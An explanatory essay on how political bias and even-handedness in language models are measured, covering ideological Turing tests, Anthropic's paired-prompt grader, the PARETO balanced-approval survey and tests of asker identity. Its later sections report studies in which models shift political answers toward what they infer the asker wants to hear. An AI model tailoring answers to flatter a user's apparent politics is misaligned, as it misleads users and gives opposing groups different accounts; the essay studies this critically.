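Short texts are easy to fake. A reader of Experimental History pointed out that nobody can tell whether the sentence "I am a Republican" is sincere, and asked why a paragraph would be much different. A hundred words leave room for two or three positions that everyone associates with the party. Mastroianni and colleagues agree that pretenders might do worse with 1,000 words or under questioning, but warn that real believers might start to look suspicious too.

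Live debate versions of the test have been used to study hostility between people who disagree. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, assigned 203 students to argue for their own or the opposite side of issues such as abortion. Of these, 153 debated a partner in an anonymous chat and 50 wrote arguments without debating. Other participants read the chats and written arguments and judged who was pretending, but could not ask questions. Arguing the opposite side reduced students' hostility toward people who disagreed with them, and about two weeks later the reduction was still detectable among the debaters but not the writers. How authentic a student seemed did not predict how much that student's attitudes changed. How convincingly someone argues for a view may therefore be a poor measure of how much of it they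 have absorbed.

Judges may also reward a stereotype of their own side. Somin suspected that he failed partly because he seemed too polite to be a liberal. Brand and colleagues say that their test favors the reasons a group's members give most often. Real but unusual members can fail for the same reason. If Jack Balkin, the originalist who defends a right to abortion, joined the chat room under a false name, many originalists would probably vote him out, while a model that repeated Scalia's best-known arguments might pass. Researchers should therefore report which real members judges reject, and how often. If judges mostly reject members with minority opinions, a model can pass by sounding more typical than the group's real members.

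Passing also doesn't show that a model captures the variety within a group, because judges usually see one impostor at a time. A model that gave every simulated Republican the same convincing statement could pass a thousand separate trials. To detect this, researchers could show Republican judges two sets of twenty statements, one from real Republicans and one from the model, and ask which set is real. Even if each of the model's statements seems convincing alone, a judge may notice that all twenty begin with taxes and that nobody mentions having voted for a Democrat.

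## Asking a grading model, and asking the people represented

Caplan's test requires a group of human judges, and developers release new models every few months, so they often have another model do the judging. Anthropic tests its Claude models for political bias this way. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, instead asked thousands of Americans to rate models' answers on issues on which the raters had taken a side.

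### A request from each side

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from current US politics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Other pairs ask for persuasive essays, research that supports a position, or funny stories that argue for one.

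The model answers the two prompts separately. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads the answers and assesses three things:

- Even-handedness is whether both answers are similarly helpful, with comparable depth and evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer mentions counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty.
- Refusals are answers that decline the request.

For even-handedness, the grader judges whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. In Anthropic's technical documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair of answers passes if the grader gives the "similar" option a probability above 50 percent. Suppose a model writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democratic healthcare policy and a few bullet points for the Republican one. The grader might put 80 percent on the Democratic answer being better, 5 percent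 on the Republican one and 15 percent on "similar", so the pair fails. If the model instead writes three good paragraphs for each party, the grader might put 90 percent on "similar", and the pair passes. A model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

This score does not show which side got the worse answer. A model that gave Republicans the worse answer in all 60 of its failed pairs would score the same as one whose 60 failures were split evenly between the parties.

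| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

All six models now have successors. Anthropic considers the top four about equally even-handed. The Claude models ran with their system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), which told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

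### What the graders agreed on

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers along with its competitors', so Anthropic had two other models regrade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet's grades matched those of Claude Opus 4.1 94 percent of the time and those of GPT-5 92 percent of the time. Human graders doing a similar task agreed with one another 85 percent of the time.

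But most pairs pass, so chance accounts for much of this agreement. Corrected for chance, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76 for the two Claude models and 0.55 for Sonnet and GPT-5, which Anthropic calls moderate.

Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked, for example by only saying that the issue is complex. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Claude's grading seems closer to the instructions, which ask for equally helpful answers with similar evidence and persuasiveness, but Llama's low score partly reflects how strictly Claude applied them.

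Anthropic points out that the models were more consistent than the human graders. Consistency is useful for judging whether an answer is a refusal, but less clearly so for judging a political argument, because human graders may disagree along political lines. Grades from a model that always gives the same verdict cannot show that Republicans were satisfied with an answer and Democrats were not.

### Two equally poor portrayals

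Anthropic says it wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". Its paired-prompt test is less demanding, because it measures only whether the two sides get equal treatment.

Suppose a model writes two essays about gun control. In one, gun owners care only about being able to overthrow a tyrannical government. In the other, their opponents want to confiscate every weapon in the country. If the essays are equally fluent, long and well supplied with statistics, the grader could reasonably call them similar, and the pair would pass. But most people on either side would reject the essay meant to represent their views.

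Two essays could also fail even if each represents its side faithfully. The grading criteria for arguments favor reputable statistics, concrete examples and expert testimony. Many opponents of abortion argue from the moral status of the fetus, which statistics cannot establish, while supporters of legal abortion may cite evidence about women's health. A grader might therefore find the essay for legal abortion better supported. The model could raise its score by adding statistics to the essay against abortion, though many opponents consider such statistics irrelevant.

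The measure of opposing perspectives fits the goal even less well. Anthropic treats a higher score as better, but people making the case for their own side seldom concede the other side's points. The grader's five-point scale gives the highest mark to an answer that hedges so much that its position is hard to find. Caveats may help a user who wants to be well informed, but they get in the way for someone who wants to hear the argument as a believer would make it.

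### Scores near the ceiling

Recent models score so high on this test that it can measure little further improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent on even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user.

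*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that in October Anthropic announced scores of 99 percent for three still newer models. The site ran 36 prompt pairs of its own through two of those models, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 pairs. Even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8 percent, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the 99 percent.

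A recent model can look very different when judged by a different criterion. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to rescore answers from a Washington Post experiment. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 72.6 percent showed at least some preference for left-wing arguments, but only 21.1 percent failed to present right-wing arguments in substance. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5 percent of answers showed a leftward preference. The 72.6 percent figure would matter to a conservative who wants the model to show no preference, and the 21.1 percent figure would matter to one who only wants conservative arguments to be presented.

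### Balanced approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025) suggested letting the people on each side decide what counts as fair. He took the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The test in that policy is whether all the major participants in a dispute could look at an article and agree that it presents their views accurately, even if they disagree with one another. Stray proposed that a model should, by default, give the answer that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible, which he called maximum equal approval.

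Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formal definition and tested it. Each answer gets an approval score from each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval is the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores. Here is an invented example about gun control:

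| Answer | Approval from supporters of gun control | Approval from supporters of gun rights | Gap | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for gun control | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Leans toward gun control | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Gives each side's case | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Says only that the issue is complex | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The vague answer has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that gives each side's case. That answer has the smallest gap of the other three and is the answer of maximum equal approval.

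The scores are average ratings, not percentages of people. Raters said how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers counted "strongly disagree" as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means the average rating was between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree".

### What 7,434 people approved of

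The resulting dataset, PARETO, covers 20 American issues that are mainly about values, such as abortion, the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, Stray and colleagues collected ten prompts, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. The prompts range from neutral questions to ones strongly charged for or against a policy. Five models wrote default answers of about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph of equal length for each side.

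The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues. For each issue they then read one answer, without knowing how the researchers had produced it, and responded to seven statements about it. That makes 29,736 readings and 208,152 ratings.

The researchers assigned people to sides by their position on the issue, so a Republican who opposed the death penalty counted as an opponent of it. This mattered because most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues. A simulated conservative who took the conservative side on all four would be less typical than one might expect.

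| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 of 20 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
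| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

The balanced answer did best. It scored 0.08 higher than GPT-5.4's default answer with the conservative side and only 0.03 lower with the liberal side.

A small gap between the two sides' averages is not enough. Grok's averages for liberals and conservatives were almost equal, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The averages also hide large differences between issues, since Grok's answers did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in earlier ratings, users judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, and that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all of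 them. Those users rated an earlier set of models, and they rated slant instead of approval.

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. A score of 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree", though Stray and colleagues call scores above it high approval. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Abortion and healthcare were among the hardest issues.

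Liberals and conservatives each gave the balanced answer about 0.06 less approval than their own side's case. The gap was larger on some issues, at 0.26 for conservatives on abortion and 0.14 for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Yet people's average agreement that the answer was fair was nearly the same whether they read the balanced answer or their own side's case.

### Members judging the case for their own side

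The one-sided arguments are the closest test of whether a model can represent a group, because people on each side judged the model's version of their own case. Conservatives rated the conservative argument 0.74 on average, and liberals rated the liberal one 0.75, both about equal to "agree". By this measure, GPT-5.4 portrayed the two sides equally well. Conservatives liked the conservative argument best on 17 issues. Liberals liked the liberal argument best on 14 and preferred a default or balanced answer on the other six.

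Participants also rarely complained of distortion in their written comments. They strongly disliked an answer in about 8 percent of readings. In those cases, about 5 percent of comments on default and one-sided answers, and 1 percent of comments on balanced answers, were complaints that the model had misrepresented someone's views. Complaints of bias were far more common. Even among people who disliked a balanced answer, 45 percent called it one-sided, though it gave both sides equal space. People with strong views tend to see balanced coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. A model sorted the comments, so these percentages are approximate.

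People may approve of an argument without recognizing it as their own. Someone who opposes the death penalty on religious grounds may give a high rating to a clear essay about wrongful convictions, and the rating would not show that their own reasons are different. Participants also read only one answer per issue, so none of them could notice if the model gave every conservative similar arguments.

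The survey also included no arguments by real supporters of each side to compare with the model's. The model's 0.74 would be excellent if conservatives rated essays by other conservatives at 0.75, but would look much less impressive if they rated them at 0.90.

### Whether a model could replace the raters

PARETO did not test how well a grading model predicts people's verdicts. Stray and colleagues suggest doing this in future work by building synthetic survey respondents and checking them against the existing ratings.

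The data would also allow a direct check on Anthropic's method. For each of its 200 prompts, PARETO pairs an argument for the policy with an argument against it. Researchers could have Anthropic's grader compare the two and then look at how each side rated its own argument. If the grader rated the arguments similarly helpful on an issue where only one side was happy with its own, that would show that a model's judgment of equal treatment can miss a bad portrayal. Each argument had only about 19 readers, and only some of them belonged to the side it defended, so researchers would have to combine the ten prompts on each issue.

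Synthetic respondents might reject balanced answers that real partisans accept if they were as hostile to the other party as Michailidis and colleagues' simulated partisans. A model trained on their verdicts could then learn to avoid those answers.

A cheaper compromise could follow *MoReBench*, in which experts wrote the grading criteria and a model applied them. Members of each side could list the points that a fair statement of their view must include and the mistakes outsiders usually make. A model could then check thousands of answers against these lists. Members would still need to grade a sample themselves, because an answer might include every required point and still not be one that any member would accept as a statement of their view.

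### Objections to balanced approval

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true political neutrality impossible and recommends approximating it. Balanced approval is one approximation, and Stray and colleagues discuss several objections to it.

Both sides might approve of an answer that contains a falsehood. Andrew Hall, who studies how users perceive political slant, similarly told Stanford GSB that what users consider neutral may not be factually correct. Stray and colleagues reply that they chose disputes about values, and that most real controversies mix values with facts. They also expect people to give a lower rating to an answer that uses misleading claims against them, which would push models toward accuracy, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this. It would work only when the other side can spot the false claim, which many readers could not do in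 a dispute over vaccine research, for example.

False beliefs are even harder to portray faithfully. Stray's earlier essay considers people who think the earth is flat. Hedging about the earth's shape with everyone would be tiresome, but Stray would have a model include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them, in the hope that the user finds the arguments for a round earth more convincing. An answer that left out the group's false claims would describe the group less accurately, though it would be more accurate about the earth. A model can be accurate about both by attributing the claims to the group and then saying they are wrong, though the group might not approve.

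Many issues also have more than two sides. PARETO's abortion question, for example, groups people who want abortion legal in every case with those who want it legal in most. If the first group disliked an answer and the larger second group liked it, the side's average approval could still be high. An answer could therefore have balanced approval while failing to represent a minority on each side, which is a form of flattening.

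The mathematical definition extends to any number of sides, but someone has to decide which ones count. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing them based on the distribution of opinion. If an answer has room for four sides, any group that shares a position and makes up at least a quarter of the population is guaranteed representation. This method includes positions because people hold them, not because they are well argued. It may suit national politics, but it would exclude most interpretive communities. Originalist scholars are a tiny fraction of Americans, and the few who think the Constitution protects abortion are a small fraction of those scholars. To represent them, a developer would have to survey legal scholars instead of the general public.

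Equal approval could be unjust when the sides have unequal power. A well-known criticism is that treating an oppressed group and its oppressors alike preserves the oppression. Stray and colleagues answer that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, and that equal approval gives each of its members more weight. They add that openly favoring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that the sides often disagree about which has more power. They offer these as reasons to make equal approval the default, and accept that another rule may sometimes be better.

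Repeating dangerous ideas may spread them, but Stray and colleagues think that an idea with enough supporters to cause a real controversy has already spread. They also think that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

### Who the model thinks is asking

A model's answer may depend on who seems to be asking, while both evaluations assume that it depends only on the question. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, political questions and changed only a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

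The main comparison used 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each one, Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether the model's answer was closer to the answers of real Democrats or real Republicans. The ranges cover the six models:

| Who was asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of "not stated" |
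| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

With a conservative asker, all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions, but they moved much less with a progressive asker. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that when the prompt gives no identity, the models already assume the asker wants a liberal answer. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time for an unidentified asker, 87 percent for a progressive and 19 percent for a conservative. When asked to describe the unidentified asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies.

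The models may instead have taken "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, which would make this a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains only part of the effect. They point out that the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right, and argue that models with firm liberal views would have resisted. But the same pattern would appear if every model had followed the instruction and arrived at roughly the same conservative position, since those that started furthest left had furthest to move. Rewording the sentence as "I am a conservative Republican. What is your view?" might help separate the explanations.

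There is also some evidence that the models' leftward lean is not mainly an adaptation to academic askers. Törnberg and Schimmel tried presenting the asker as a retiree, as an ordinary American and as a student. The retiree and the ordinary American moved the answers slightly to the right, by about 0.03 on a measure where the conservative Republican moved them by 0.47, and the student made almost no difference. If the lean were only an adaptation to professors, the retiree should have changed the answers more. The models do seem to adapt to the asker, but most of the lean remained for every asker who did not announce conservative politics.

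An audit that uses a single prompt therefore measures a model's answers to one kind of person. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that many studies of political bias rely on multiple-choice questions or agreement ratings from a single prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting how much the results change.

This affects the paired prompts too. Judging only from the prompt, someone who asks for the best case for Republican healthcare policy is probably a Republican. Anthropic deliberately included the different ways users of different political leanings might ask for help. A model could therefore score highly by giving each side's supporters a good version of their own case, even if it gives their opponents a different one.

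In PARETO, people on both sides rated answers to prompts that someone else had written, and they gave lower approval to answers to politically charged prompts than to neutral ones. The models may have tailored their answers to the apparent views of the person asking, with whom half the raters disagreed. Charged questions may also be harder to answer well.

Researchers could test this by having a self-described Democrat and a self-described Republican each ask for the best Republican case on healthcare. Republican judges would rate both answers without knowing who had asked. Researchers would then repeat the test with the Democratic case and Democratic judges. A model that represents Republicans accurately should give both askers an argument that Republicans accept. If the Democrat's version scored lower, the model would be giving Democrats a worse account of the Republican case than it gives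 Republicans. Neither Anthropic's test nor PARETO was designed to detect such a difference.
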